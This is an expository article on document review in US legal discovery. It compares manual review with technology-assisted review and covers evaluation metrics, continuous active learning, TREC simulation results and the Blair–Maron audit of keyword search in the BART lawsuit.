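# Manual Review and Technology-Assisted Review in Legal Discovery

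## The review task and how its quality is measured

Discovery is the pretrial stage of a civil lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other. Companies now keep most of what their employees write, so a single demand can cover millions of emails and files, and someone has to decide which to hand over. Lawyers call this work document review and do it in two main ways. In manual review, people read and label every document in the collection. In technology-assisted review (TAR), software ranks or labels the documents, guided by written instructions or by human judgments on a small part of the collection.

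Lawyers and computer scientists have argued since the 2000s over whether manual or technology-assisted review finds more of the documents the other side requested, and with fewer mistakes. The argument is of some interest outside the courts because it concerns people who are responsible for a machine's judgments about more text than they can read.

### What the law requires

Document discovery begins with a production request. *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the request to describe each item or category "with reasonable particularity", and normally gives the other side 30 days to answer. A request might ask for all communications about the price of a certain product over three years. Any document that falls within the request is responsive.

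The American test for which documents count is easy to meet. A document has to fit the request, but it doesn't have to matter to the case (Oard and Webber, 2013, *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*), so a routine email about pricing that fits the request counts just as a confession would. Other countries are more restrictive. In Germany, for example, a party to a lawsuit can demand only documents it can identify individually.

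The requesting side writes its request without having seen the files, and the producing side, which holds them, searches them on its opponent's behalf. The requesting side sees the documents it receives but cannot directly see what the search left out.

A party may withhold some responsive documents, mainly confidential communications between lawyer and client and material prepared for the litigation itself. Lawyers call both privileged. The party must say that it is withholding them and describe them well enough for the other side to assess the claim. If it hands one over by accident, the rules let it demand the document back, but the opponent has by then read it, and a court may decide that a careless party has given up the privilege. A review can therefore fail by producing too many documents as well as too few. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More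 Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) cites a 2010 case in which a plaintiff had produced over 30% too many documents, and the court counted that towards a loss of privilege.

A lawyer, or a party without one, must sign the response to a discovery request. Under Rule 26(g), the signer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge "formed after a reasonable inquiry", the response follows the rules, serves no improper purpose and is neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome. If the signer breaks this rule without substantial justification, the court must impose a sanction. The signer has to certify that the contents are "complete and correct" only for disclosures that a party makes without waiting for a request, so a lawyer who signs a response to a request vouches for a reasonable inquiry but does not guarantee a perfect result.

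Under Rule 37(a)(4), an incomplete response counts as no response when the other side asks the court to compel production. But Rule 26(b)(1) limits discovery to what is "proportional to the needs of the case", given the money and issues at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. The committee note in EDRM's *Rule 26*, a page from an industry association, explains that the 2015 amendment moved these existing factors into the definition of what is discoverable.

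None of these rules specifies what percentage of the responsive documents a party must find. The Sedona Conference's *Best Practices Commentary on the Use of Search and Information Retrieval Methods* (2007), a guide from an influential association of legal practitioners, states that the law does not require perfection in responding to discovery. A party that misses a fifth of the responsive documents may therefore still have done its duty, depending on what was at stake and how it searched.

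### Why review costs so much

Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of RAND, a US policy research institute, collected cost data from eight very large companies for *Where the Money Goes* (2012) and obtained usable figures for 57 cases. Review typically accounted for 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents, processing for 19%, and collection for 8%. The companies had volunteered and chosen their own cases, so these figures describe some large litigants of that period, not litigation in general.

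A more recent but less firm figure comes from the trade publisher ComplexDiscovery. Its *Market Intelligence* puts review at 62% of worldwide spending on the same three tasks in 2025, which it estimates at about $19.61 billion in total. Since this is a market estimate and RAND's number is a median over a few dozen cases, the gap between 73% and 62% doesn't measure a decline. By either figure, review costs more than the other two tasks combined.

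The Sedona commentary assumed that one gigabyte of data holds 80,000 pages, or 8,000 documents of ten pages each. A junior lawyer reviewing 50 documents an hour needs 160 hours to finish. At $200 an hour, that review costs $32,000, while storing the same gigabyte cost about a dollar.

The cost of review rises with the number of documents, and reading faster doesn't help much. The highest pace RAND found claimed for unassisted review was around 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. A trained speed reader skims about 1,000 words a minute and takes in half of them. In 36 seconds, that reader covers 600 words, a page and a half, with no time left to think about the answer or click a button. Companies had already turned to contract lawyers for cheaper labour, and Pace and Zakaras doubted that American rates could fall much further.

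### How a managed manual review works

Except in the smallest cases, hardly anyone reads every document. *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2018) describes how the team first culls the collection, keeping only files from certain employees or dates, or documents that contain chosen search terms. Software also removes duplicates, which can make up a large share of the collection. In a set of emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron that researchers often use for tests, 63% of the messages duplicated others. Even after culling, non-responsive documents often outnumber responsive ones ten to one.

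The senior lawyers on the case, who are the subject-matter experts, then write a coding guide that explains what counts as responsive to the request, usually with examples and some rulings on borderline cases. First-pass reviewers, mostly contract lawyers or junior associates, apply the guide to each document in turn and code it as responsive or not. They may also add tags for privilege, confidentiality, particular issues in the case, or unusual importance.

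Many documents make no sense alone. Oard and Webber give the example of an email that only cheerfully agrees to go ahead, whose meaning depends on whether the previous message proposed a murder or a lunch. Reviewers therefore often look at whole email threads together, and the producing party generally treats a message and its attachments as one unit.

A reviewer with more authority checks part of the work and corrects it where needed. If the two levels disagree too often, the managers look for the cause and may send documents back for another reading. Privilege often gets a separate review, which is expensive because it requires legal expertise. But Grossman and Cormack stress in their 2018 chapter that the great majority of documents are read only once, and that the first reviewer's decision is final. The quality of a managed review therefore depends mostly on single quick readings by the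 least senior people on the team.

Review speed varies a good deal. Oard and Webber gathered figures from the legal track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly research exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Reviewers there averaged 24.7 documents an hour in 2006, with a range from 12.3 to 67.5 depending on the topic, and slightly over 20 an hour in the next two years. Oard and Webber also cite a source that puts the industry average at 50 to 60. At 50 an hour, a million documents take 20,000 hours, which is a year's work for ten people, compared with about twenty people at the 2006 TREC average.

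### Scoring a review

In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 documents, 100 are responsive. Knowing this requires a gold standard, the set of judgments that the scorer treats as correct. We assume for now that it contains no errors. A review marks 120 documents as responsive, and 80 of them are. The rest of the collection goes into the discard pile.

| | Truly responsive | Truly non-responsive | Total |
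|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 80 (true positives, TP) | 40 (false positives, FP) | 120 |
| Discard pile | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 9,860 (true negatives, TN) | 9,880 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

All the usual measures come from these four counts.

| Measure | What it gives | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richness | Share of the collection that is responsive | (TP + FN) / all documents | 100 / 10,000 = 1% |
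| Recall | Share of the responsive documents that the review found | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Precision | Share of the documents marked responsive that really are | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 120 = 66.7% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of recall and precision | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 160 / 220 = 72.7% |
| Elusion | Share of the discard pile that is responsive | FN / (FN + TN) | 20 / 9,880 = 0.2% |
| Overlap | Documents both sides mark responsive, out of those either marks | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 80 / 140 = 57.1% |
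| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are right | (TP + TN) / all documents | 9,940 / 10,000 = 99.4% |

Accuracy, the measure most people would choose first, is close to useless here because 9,900 of the 10,000 documents are non-responsive. A team that marked the whole collection non-responsive without opening a document would score 99%. The real review, which found 80 of the 100 responsive documents, scores only 0.4 percentage points higher, at 99.4%.

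Elusion has a milder form of the same problem. The lazy team discards the entire collection, so its elusion is only 1% even though its recall is zero. Elusion also changes with decisions unrelated to the review. If someone had removed 8,000 obviously irrelevant files beforehand, the same review with the same 20 misses would have an elusion of 20 / 1,880, or 1.1%, five times the earlier figure. Its recall would still be 80%. Lawyers use elusion anyway because they can estimate it easily by reading a sample of the discard pile. In a real case, nobody has the full table above, so the team must estimate recall from samples too.

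Recall and precision trade off against each other. A party that hands over all 10,000 documents has perfect recall but a precision of 1%. F1 combines the two into a score that stays close to the lower one, so this party's F1 is about 2%, whereas the ordinary average would be 50.5%. But F1 gives recall and precision equal weight, and the parties to a lawsuit may not, since the requesting party worries mainly about relevant documents that are missing.

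Two further limits apply even to recall. It gives every responsive document equal weight, so a review can score 80% and still miss the email that would have decided the case. It also depends on the stage of the process from which it is measured. Suppose a review team finds 80 of the 100 responsive documents it is given, but the search terms used for culling had already removed another 50. The team could still report 80% recall, although the process as a whole found only 80 of 150, or 53%. Grossman and Cormack object that recall figures all too often cover only the software's selection of documents, as if the culling before it and the human coding after it were flawless.

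Overlap, which statisticians call the Jaccard index, compares two reviewers without needing a gold standard. In Grossman and Cormack's example, one reviewer picks documents {W, X, Y, Z} and another picks {V, W, X}. Both pick W and X, and between them they pick five different documents, so the overlap is 2/5, or 40%.

The same five letters show how much a reviewer's scores depend on the gold standard. If the second reviewer's decisions are treated as correct, the first reviewer has a recall of 2/3 and a precision of 1/2, but if the first reviewer's are, the second has a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 2/3. The gold standard in the invented collection was assumed to be infallible. In an actual test, it is one or more other people's reading of the request, and any mistakes they make affect the score of the review being tested.

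### The belief that reading everything is best

For a long time lawyers didn't see this as a problem because they considered manual review the gold standard. The 2007 Sedona Conference commentary called it a "myth" that human review of large volumes is as accurate and complete as possible, "perhaps even perfect", and the standard for judging every other kind of search. Courts later cited the commentary as an authority, as The Sedona Conference noted in its 2013 revision.

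"Myth" was a strong word for the evidence available at the time. The commentary relied on a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, in which lawyers searched a collection with keyword queries until they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents. According to Oard and Webber, the true figure was around 20%, estimated from a sample of the remaining documents. This reflects badly on the queries and on the lawyers' confidence in them, but the study did not test exhaustive manual review, because nobody read the whole collection. The commentary also drew on advice from a panel of vendors, and it conceded in the same passage that whether manual or automated review was better was still an open question.

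Grossman and Cormack, who develop and advocate a form of TAR, observed in 2011 that the literature held little scientific evidence for or against the belief that a person who examines every document will identify, as nearly as possible, all and only the ones that should go to the other side. They framed this belief as a question that an experiment could answer.

Having someone look at every document does not guarantee high recall. A reviewer who had 36 seconds for each document could have seen all 20 responsive documents in the discard pile above and coded them wrongly. It's easy to see why lawyers would assume otherwise, because manual review is the only method in which every document in the collection is read, and a lawyer who must certify a reasonable inquiry can point to that.

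## How machine-ranked review works and what simulations show

In the usual form of technology-assisted review, software ranks documents by how likely they are to be responsive, and people read from the top and leave most of the low-ranked ones unread, so the result depends on how good the ranking is.

### From words to a score

The software first turns each document into numbers, usually by counting words. Zhang, Cormack and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Sentence-Level Relevance Feedback for High-Recall Information Retrieval*, use a typical scheme. It reduces words to their stems, so that "pricing" and "priced" count as one word, and ignores any word that occurs only once in the collection. Every other word in a document gets a weight:

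weight = (1 + log tf) × log(N / df)

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, N is the number of documents in the collection, and df is the number of documents that contain the word. Word order does not affect the weight. Suppose a document in a collection of one million uses "prepay" and "meeting" three times each. If 1,000 documents contain "prepay" and 200,000 contain "meeting", the weights (with natural logarithms) are 14.5 and 3.4. The rare word gets about four times the weight because it narrows down the subject far more.

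A classifier then combines these weights into a score. In logistic regression, every word has a coefficient. The software multiplies each word's weight by its coefficient, adds the results into a total, z, and converts z to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). Training finds coefficients that give high scores to the documents people have labelled responsive and low scores to the others. A penalty on large coefficients keeps an odd word that appears in a handful of examples from dominating the score.

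Another common classifier, the support vector machine, finds the boundary that separates the two groups by the widest margin. Both types are used in practice. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2024) describes a large Irish case in which reviewers used one tool of each type on the same documents.

### Which documents people label

The classifier needs labelled examples, and TAR methods differ mainly in how they choose them. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) distinguishes three protocols.

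In simple passive learning, people choose the training documents without using the classifier's output, typically by random sampling. They label the sample and train the software on it, adding more random documents if the results look inadequate. Once they are satisfied, the software ranks the collection a final time and people review the top of the list.

Simple active learning also has a training phase followed by a review phase, but the software selects training documents with scores near the boundary, where its classifications are least certain. Labeling these documents improves the classifier more than labeling obvious ones. The team still has to decide when training has gone far enough, a point the industry calls stabilization.

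In continuous active learning (CAL), people label the documents with the highest scores, then the software retrains on all the labels so far and ranks the remaining documents again. This repeats until the review ends, with no separate training phase. The software discards each classifier after using it to pick the next batch, so the classifier's accuracy on documents people have already read doesn't matter.

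Cormack and Grossman argue that choosing training documents at random can bias the software against whole classes of responsive documents. Some lawyers and vendors had raised the same objection to hand-picked sets and said that training documents must be random. In Cormack and Grossman's example, a collection holds a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, and 1% of each are responsive. A random training set of 1,100 documents would contain about 1,000 emails, ten of them responsive, and about 100 spreadsheets. There is a 37% chance that none of those spreadsheets is responsive, and the software may then treat every spreadsheet as unresponsive. Random selection favours common types of document. A keyword search aimed at spreadsheets could have found a responsive one.

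### Continuous active learning step by step

The 2014 version of CAL started from 1,000 documents found by keyword search. A year later, Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, published a version that needs only one document to start and leaves no settings to the user:

1. Put one responsive document in the training set. It can be a real one from a quick search, or an artificial one made from the words of the production request.
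2. Set the batch size to 1.
3. Add 100 random documents to the training set and label them non-responsive without reading them.
4. Train the classifier, then take those 100 documents out again.
5. Show reviewers the unread documents with the highest scores, as many as the batch size allows.
6. Add the reviewers' labels to the training set.
7. Increase the batch size by a tenth, rounded up.
8. Go back to step 3, until reviewers have found enough.

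Step 3 is needed because a classifier with a single responsive example has nothing to compare it with. If 1% of the collection is responsive, about one of the 100 presumed labels will be wrong, but that error lasts only one round because the next round draws a different 100 documents.

The growing batches are a compromise. Retraining after every document would let the software learn as early as possible, but rescoring the whole collection each time would take far too long when there are millions of documents. Small batches at the start give most of the benefit because early labels change the ranking most.

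This example uses the invented collection from the previous section, in which 100 of 10,000 documents are responsive. The request asks for communications about the price of a product called Lumen, and its text serves as the first document. In round one, "price" and "Lumen" get high coefficients, and the top-ranked document is an email with a price list, which the reviewer marks responsive. Round two brings up another pricing email and a newspaper cutting about share prices. The reviewer rejects the cutting, so the coefficient for "share" falls.

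All three documents in round three are responsive, and one of them refers to the price rise by its internal name, Project Heron. From then on "Heron" has a high coefficient too, so the software finds emails that never mention a price. With a keyword search, someone would have had to know the code name in advance.

The review might continue like this:

| Rounds completed | Documents reviewed | Responsive documents found | Found since the previous row |
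|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 of 6 |
| 10 | 55 | 46 | 41 of 49 |
| 13 | 94 | 72 | 26 of 39 |
| 16 | 151 | 84 | 12 of 57 |
| 20 | 265 | 91 | 7 of 114 |
| 25 | 497 | 95 | 4 of 232 |

A gain curve plots the third column against the second. Here it rises steeply at first, when almost every document is responsive, bends somewhere above 70 responsive documents, and is nearly flat by the end. Reading in random order would give a straight line with a very gentle slope, and the reviewer would have found about five responsive documents after reading 497. The flattening suggests that little is left to find, but the curve alone doesn't show how much, so reviewers need separate methods for deciding when to stop.

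### Labelling only a sample

Under CAL, someone reads every responsive document the review finds, so the work grows with the number of responsive documents and becomes a problem in large cases. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) used 45,004 documents from an archive about the opioid industry, and an estimated 7.3% were responsive. The documents came from a collection of 1.4 million, which would hold about 100,000 responsive documents at the same rate. People would have to read nearly all of those to reach high recall.

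In *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification*, Cormack and Grossman (2016) proposed a version called S-CAL that avoids this. According to a patent on the method, *Systems and methods for a scalable continuous active learning approach*, the software draws a large random sample from the collection and runs the CAL loop on it, again with growing batches. Once a batch exceeds a set limit, people label only a random part of it, and the software scales up the result. For example, if people find 12 responsive documents in a random 20 from a batch of 200, the software estimates that the batch contains 12 × 200 / 20 = 120 responsive documents.

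When the batches have used up the sample, the sum of these counts estimates richness. One version of the method in the patent raises the estimate by 5% to correct for its tendency to be low. The final classifier then scores the entire collection, and a cut-off score separates responsive from non-responsive documents. One option is to set the cut-off so that the number of documents marked responsive equals the estimated number, which should make recall and precision about equal. A party that wants higher recall can choose a lower cut-off and accept more false positives.

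The number of human labels grows very slowly as the sample grows. Each batch is a tenth larger than the one before, so doubling the sample adds only about seven batches. At 20 labels per batch, reviewers read about 145 more documents, however large the sample already was. However, the software classifies nearly all the documents by itself, and any errors in the human labels carry over into its estimate of its own recall.

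In their 2026 test, Cormack and Grossman trained S-CAL on 2,000 labels from first-pass reviewers and compared its output with a subject-matter expert's judgments on a random sample of 1,000 documents. The overlap between S-CAL and the expert was 0.36, slightly more than the 0.32 between the first-pass reviewers and the expert. The expert found only 73 responsive documents in the sample, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Converting the documents into numbers took less than an hour, and training and running the classifier then took eight seconds on ordinary hardware.

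### Stored labels in place of a reviewer

A fair test of three protocols with live reviewers would need three fresh teams for every request, each reading thousands of documents. Researchers therefore usually simulate the reviewer. They take a collection that people have already labelled and hide the labels from the software. Whenever the software picks a document for review, the test program reveals that document's label. Every method can be tested with the same labels, so none benefits from having a better reviewer.

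In 2014, Cormack and Grossman used one set of labels, the training standard, to simulate the reviewer's decisions and a separate set, the gold standard, to measure recall. Their simulated reviewer could therefore make mistakes. In one case, only 31% of the documents it marked responsive were responsive by the gold standard. Many later simulations use the same labels for both purposes, so their simulated reviewer is always right.

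Even a fallible simulated reviewer differs from a person, because its labels don't depend on fatigue or document order. People's judgments change with the order of the documents and with how many responsive ones they have just seen. Cormack and Grossman conjectured that this would help CAL, because its reviewers see many responsive documents early on and often read similar ones together. The opposite is also plausible, because late in a CAL review, a person who has just rejected a hundred documents in a row may well reject a responsive one.

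Simulations also treat the stored labels as correct. In most collections, a document that nobody labelled counts as non-responsive, so a method gets no credit for finding responsive documents that the original reviewers never saw. This problem particularly affected the four real legal matters in the 2014 study, where the gold standard was the set of documents that the original review had produced to the other side. A simulation can compare rankings under equal conditions, but it's a poor guide to the recall a real team would reach.

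### The 2014 comparison

Cormack and Grossman ran the three protocols on eight review tasks. Four were requests that the TREC legal track had written for a collection of Enron emails, and the other four came from real legal matters. They counted how many documents the simulated reviewer had to read, across training and review, before reaching 75% recall.

| Task | Documents in collection | Responsive documents | CAL | Training on uncertain documents | Training on random documents |
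|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron: prepay transactions | 723,537 | 2,454 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 56,000 |
| Enron: transactions under an accounting rule | 723,537 | 9,514 | 11,000 | 12,000 | 26,000 |
| Enron: financial forecasts | 723,537 | 1,826 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 99,000 |
| Enron: fantasy football | 723,537 | 8,850 | 11,000 | 13,000 | 35,000 |
| Matter A | 1,118,116 | 4,001 | 11,000 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
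| Matter B | 409,277 | 6,236 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Matter C | 293,549 | 1,170 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Matter D | 405,796 | 15,926 | 18,000 | 18,000 | 37,000 |

Random training took more reading than CAL on all eight tasks, from just under twice to over sixteen times as much. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of one needing less reading on all eight tasks would be under 1%. Training on uncertain documents tied with CAL on two tasks and took slightly more reading on the other six.

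The last two columns show best-case results, because Cormack and Grossman tried a hundred points at which to stop training for both protocols and reported the best. On the prepay request, a team that trained on 5,000 uncertain documents would have needed to read 7,000 in total, but a team that stopped training at 2,000 would have needed to read 237,000. A real team can't know the best stopping point in advance. CAL avoids this choice, which is arguably a bigger advantage than the one or two thousand documents it saves in the table.

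In a variant of the experiment, CAL started from 1,000 random documents instead of the results of a keyword search. This made little difference on seven tasks, but CAL did far worse on the forecasts request, for which the random set contained only two responsive documents. It had to go through 637,000 documents, or 88% of the collection, to reach 75% recall. When it started from a search for words such as "forecast" and "earnings", it had to go through 6,000.

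CAL's own developers produced these results, although they published their test software. For the Enron tasks, the stored labels came from Cormack's earlier TREC entry, which used the method that CAL generalises, but the gold standard was a separate sample that TREC judged. No collection was more than 4% responsive, and Cormack and Grossman expected CAL's lead over random training to shrink in richer collections. They also assumed, when counting effort, that people read everything the software retrieves. A party willing to produce documents unread would save much of that effort under any protocol.

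On the prepay request, Cormack and Grossman's 2015 version reached 75% recall after 2,200 to 2,400 documents, compared with 3,400 for the older CAL using the same word weights. Across more than 200 topics, many from news archives, it matched or beat the alternatives in the great majority of cases. It made little difference whether the starting document was random, found by a search or made from the request itself. In the few failures, the software found almost nothing beyond its starting document, which a user would notice quickly and replace with another.

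### The Total Recall tracks

In 2015 and 2016, TREC ran the Total Recall track, a public competition on the same problem. A server held the documents and their labels. Teams submitted documents one at a time and immediately learned whether each was responsive. Automatic entries had to run without human help, while people working on manual entries could search the collection, read documents and choose what to submit. The organisers supplied the 2015 form of CAL as a baseline.

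Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2016) report in *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* that no entry in either year consistently found more documents with less effort than the baseline. Several automatic entries adapted from the baseline came close to it, and one seemed slightly better on one collection but took over ten times as long to run.

The main 2016 test used 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida and 34 topics, such as bottled water and the 2000 election recount. One measure was R-precision, the share of a collection's R responsive documents that a method has found once R documents have gone to the reviewer. Recall and precision are equal at that point, and a perfect ranking would score 1. In the invented Lumen review, R is 100 and the reviewer had found 72 responsive documents after reading 94, so the score would be a little above 0.72.

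The baseline scored 0.71 in the main test, and the two manual entries, both from commercial teams, scored 0.67 and 0.51. *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) examines whether this ranking can be trusted. The gap between 0.71 and 0.67 was not statistically significant. But the team that scored 0.67 had read more than a hundred documents per topic beforehand without submitting them all, so its score did not reflect all the reading it had done. On one topic with 38 responsive documents, it read 83 and submitted only the 38 it thought responsive, of which 33 were. After 83 documents, the baseline had found 37. When Grossman and colleagues gave every entry the same allowance for prior reading, the baseline scored 0.79 and the manual entries scored 0.67 and 0.61.

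The team that scored 0.51 objected instead that many of its documents had never received a label and so counted as non-responsive by default. Cormack read a sample of 340 documents without knowing which were labelled, and judged 10% of the unlabelled ones responsive, compared with 79% of the labelled ones. The missing labels therefore explain little of the low score.

Skilled searchers had won in earlier TREC exercises, and the organisers were surprised when they didn't this time. Two manual entries are weak evidence for a general claim about human skill, and the organisers were judging their own baseline. But others can repeat the checks behind their corrections, and the baseline did at least as well as the manual entries.

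The track also tested whether software with high overall recall still missed important documents or minor subtopics. Recall for the documents that assessors had marked as important was slightly higher than for responsive documents overall. Assessors had also sorted the responsive emails into 348 subtopics, and average recall across these was about the same as across whole topics. These results suggest that the software did not systematically miss important documents or minor subtopics.

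The other worry, about whose labels count as the truth, turned out to be more serious. Three more assessors judged a small sample of documents for each topic. Even the best entries reached a recall of only about 0.7 when measured against any one of these assessors' labels, whereas the baseline's recall against the original labels was around 0.95 by the point where it would have stopped. The order of the entries hardly changed, which supports using simulations to compare methods. But a recall of 95% in a simulation means finding 95% of the documents that one particular assessor would have judged relevant.

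### One sentence instead of a document

If human reading is the main cost, showing reviewers less of each document might save more than a better ranking would. Zhang and colleagues simulated this on 55 topics from four collections. In their best version, the software picks the highest-scoring document as usual but shows the reviewer only its highest-scoring sentence. The reviewer's judgment of that sentence becomes the label for the whole document, and the classifier trains on the full text.

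For the same number of judgments, recall was nearly the same with single sentences as with whole documents, averaging 0.54 and 0.55 respectively after R judgments. Zhang and colleagues also measured recall by the number of sentences read, assuming that a person reads a document from the start until reaching a relevant sentence, and reads a non-relevant document to the end. After R sentences, recall was 0.54 for single sentences and 0.24 for whole documents.

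The simulation favours sentence-level review in one respect. Zhang and colleagues labelled every sentence in a non-relevant document as non-relevant, so a sentence that looks responsive out of context could never mislead their simulated reviewer. A real person could easily mistake a line about raising the price of a different product for a relevant one. Extracts do save real people time, though. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people needed about 15.5 seconds to judge a summary and 49 seconds to judge a full document, but were less likely to call a summary relevant. In another experiment, with 50 participants, people who saw one paragraph per document found significantly more relevant documents in an hour than people who saw full texts.

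### Language models inside the loop

CAL can use classifiers that do more than count words. *Goldilocks* (2021) tested BERT, an early language model that accounts for word order and context, in an active-learning loop against a logistic regression baseline. Each round retrained BERT on all the documents reviewed so far, because training only on the newest labels gave much worse results. This takes much more computation than refitting a simple classifier.

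Simple classifiers remain in use. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a tool for medical researchers who screen studies, a task much like document review. Its active-learning mode uses the word weights described above and naive Bayes, a classifier even simpler than logistic regression. This mode runs entirely in a web browser. The tool can also send abstracts to a large language model, in a separate mode outside the active-learning loop.

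A language model can also take the reviewer's place. In *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search*, Huo, Parry and colleagues (2026) treat CAL as one of several strategies for choosing which document to judge next, and use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. They compared ways of searching with several queries, but didn't run CAL itself, and scored the results against human judgments. Writing a set of alternative queries at the start and switching between their result lists found more than working down a single list, whichever search engine they used.

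Huo and colleagues also point out a practical difficulty in combining CAL with a machine reviewer. A person reads slowly enough that the classifier can usually retrain before the next document is chosen. A language model may judge documents faster than the classifier can retrain, so it would have to either wait or work from an outdated ranking.

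## Audits of real cases

A simulation treats stored labels as the truth, so it can't be used to measure how many documents a real legal team missed. That requires someone to search the files of an actual case for the missed documents. Such audits are rare because companies guard these files closely and the work is expensive. Two come up often in the debate over manual review. David Blair and M. E. Maron's 1985 study, which the Sedona commentary relied on, examined a keyword search, and a 2009 audit examined a manual review that had cost over $13 million.

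### Keyword search in the BART lawsuit

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested STAIRS, IBM's program for searching text by keyword, on just under 40,000 documents (roughly 350,000 pages). A legal team had assembled the documents to defend a large corporate lawsuit. Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, identified the case as San Francisco's suit against the contractors who had built BART, the local rapid transit system, over delays and cost overruns, with $237 million at stake.

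The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned each request into queries and sent copies of what they found to the lawyer who had written it. The lawyer graded every document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for more searching as often as needed. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. The lawyers had chosen that figure themselves, and they also wanted all the vital documents.

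Blair and Maron scored 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Precision averaged 79%, but recall averaged only 20%. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, and only one of the 40 searches reached 75%. In *Full Text Retrieval*, Blair (1986) put recall for vital documents higher, at 48% plus or minus 15 percentage points, but the lawyers had asked for all of them.

This study tested keyword searching, not document-by-document reading, though people often cite it as evidence against manual review. The lawyers were also looking for material useful to their own defence rather than for documents covered by an opponent's production request.

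### Counting documents nobody had retrieved

Blair and Maron tried to estimate how many relevant documents a search had missed by reading a random sample of the documents it did not retrieve, but they found no relevant ones. A typical request had 100 to 200 relevant documents in the collection, at most half a percent, so even a random sample of 400 would have contained only one or two.

Blair and Maron instead sampled unretrieved documents that contained some, but not all, of a query's search terms. Suppose that, in the invented collection from the earlier sections, the final query for documents about the price of Lumen was "price AND Lumen AND increase". Some unretrieved documents contain "price" and "Lumen" but not "increase", others contain only "Lumen", and so on. Each combination defines a separate group, and a query with n terms gives 2^n − 2 groups, so this one gives six. Blair and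 Maron also widened the groups with synonyms. They then sent random samples from the groups to the lawyer who had written the request, without revealing that these documents had not come from the paralegals' search.

If the Lumen search found 18 relevant documents, and the lawyer sampled 100 documents at random from a near-miss group of 600 and marked 12 as relevant, the group would hold about 72 missed documents. Estimated recall would be 18 / (18 + 72), or 20%. But the collection has 100 relevant documents, and the other ten might be emails that mention only the code name Project Heron. No near-miss group would include them, so true recall would be 18%. Apart from sampling error, the method therefore gives an upper limit on recall. Blair and Maron thought they might have found fewer than half of the relevant documents that the searches had missed.

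The lawyers' judgments were at least stable. When Blair and Maron sent them the same documents again during the six-month test, the lawyers rated some one grade lower but changed none from relevant to irrelevant or the reverse.

A weakness of the test is that some searches may have failed because the passage with the right words was never in the computer. Someone had to type in every document, and according to Blair's 1986 article, editors usually selected only the most significant passages, about 100,000 pages in all.

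### Why the searches missed so much

Blair and Maron mostly blamed vocabulary. The paralegals searched for "accident", but people who might have been at fault wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", and one set of minutes began with a remark that everybody knew why they were there. For one request, the searchers had used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that brought up relevant documents. Another search began with "trap correction", which other documents called the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and, in the city where engineers had tested it, the "air truck". Blair and Maron spent over 40 hours tracing these names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

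The size of the collection made relevant documents harder to find. Some single words brought up more than 10,000 documents, so the searchers added more words with AND until the list was short enough to read. Blair and Maron's calculation assumes a 70% chance that a searcher thinks of a particular word and a 70% chance that a relevant document contains it, and treats the words as independent. A query for one such word finds the document with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. A query that requires five such words finds it with probability 0.7^10, which is under 3%. Words about the same subject tend to occur together, so the real loss is probably smaller, but adding a word with AND never retrieves more documents.

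### Why the lawyers thought they had finished

The lawyers overestimated their recall even though they and the paralegals had spent a year choosing the 40,000 documents, and so had already seen the ones their searches missed. Sometimes a lawyer remembered more documents than a search had found and asked for further searching, but still ended up satisfied. Blair attributed this in 1996 to people remembering the gist of what they have read but forgetting the exact words needed for a keyword search.

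A 1986 test by Blair found little support for the idea that the lawyers had confused precision with recall. About four in five of the documents they received were relevant, but they had asked for more searching on several requests whose first results were over 75% relevant, and had accepted other results after precision fell sharply. A simpler explanation is that a searcher sees plenty of relevant documents and has nothing to compare them with.

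*Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard, Baron and colleagues, 2010) cites the study as evidence that lawyers greatly overestimate their recall. Two lawyers and two paralegals are a small sample for a claim about a profession, but other people have made the same mistake. Grossman and Cormack cite a 2009 experiment in which most participants thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, while average recall was 7%.

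The mistake may not have harmed the defence. The parties had settled before the test took place, and Blair reports that they did so partly because the defence had convinced the city that it had better control of its documents.

### Salton's objection

Gerard Salton, whose own experiments had favoured automatic text searching, thought the searchers could have done much better with the same software. With precision at 79%, they could have used broader queries to raise recall, accepting some loss of precision. In *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986), he pointed out that they could have shortened words to their stems, added synonyms, or had STAIRS rank the results.

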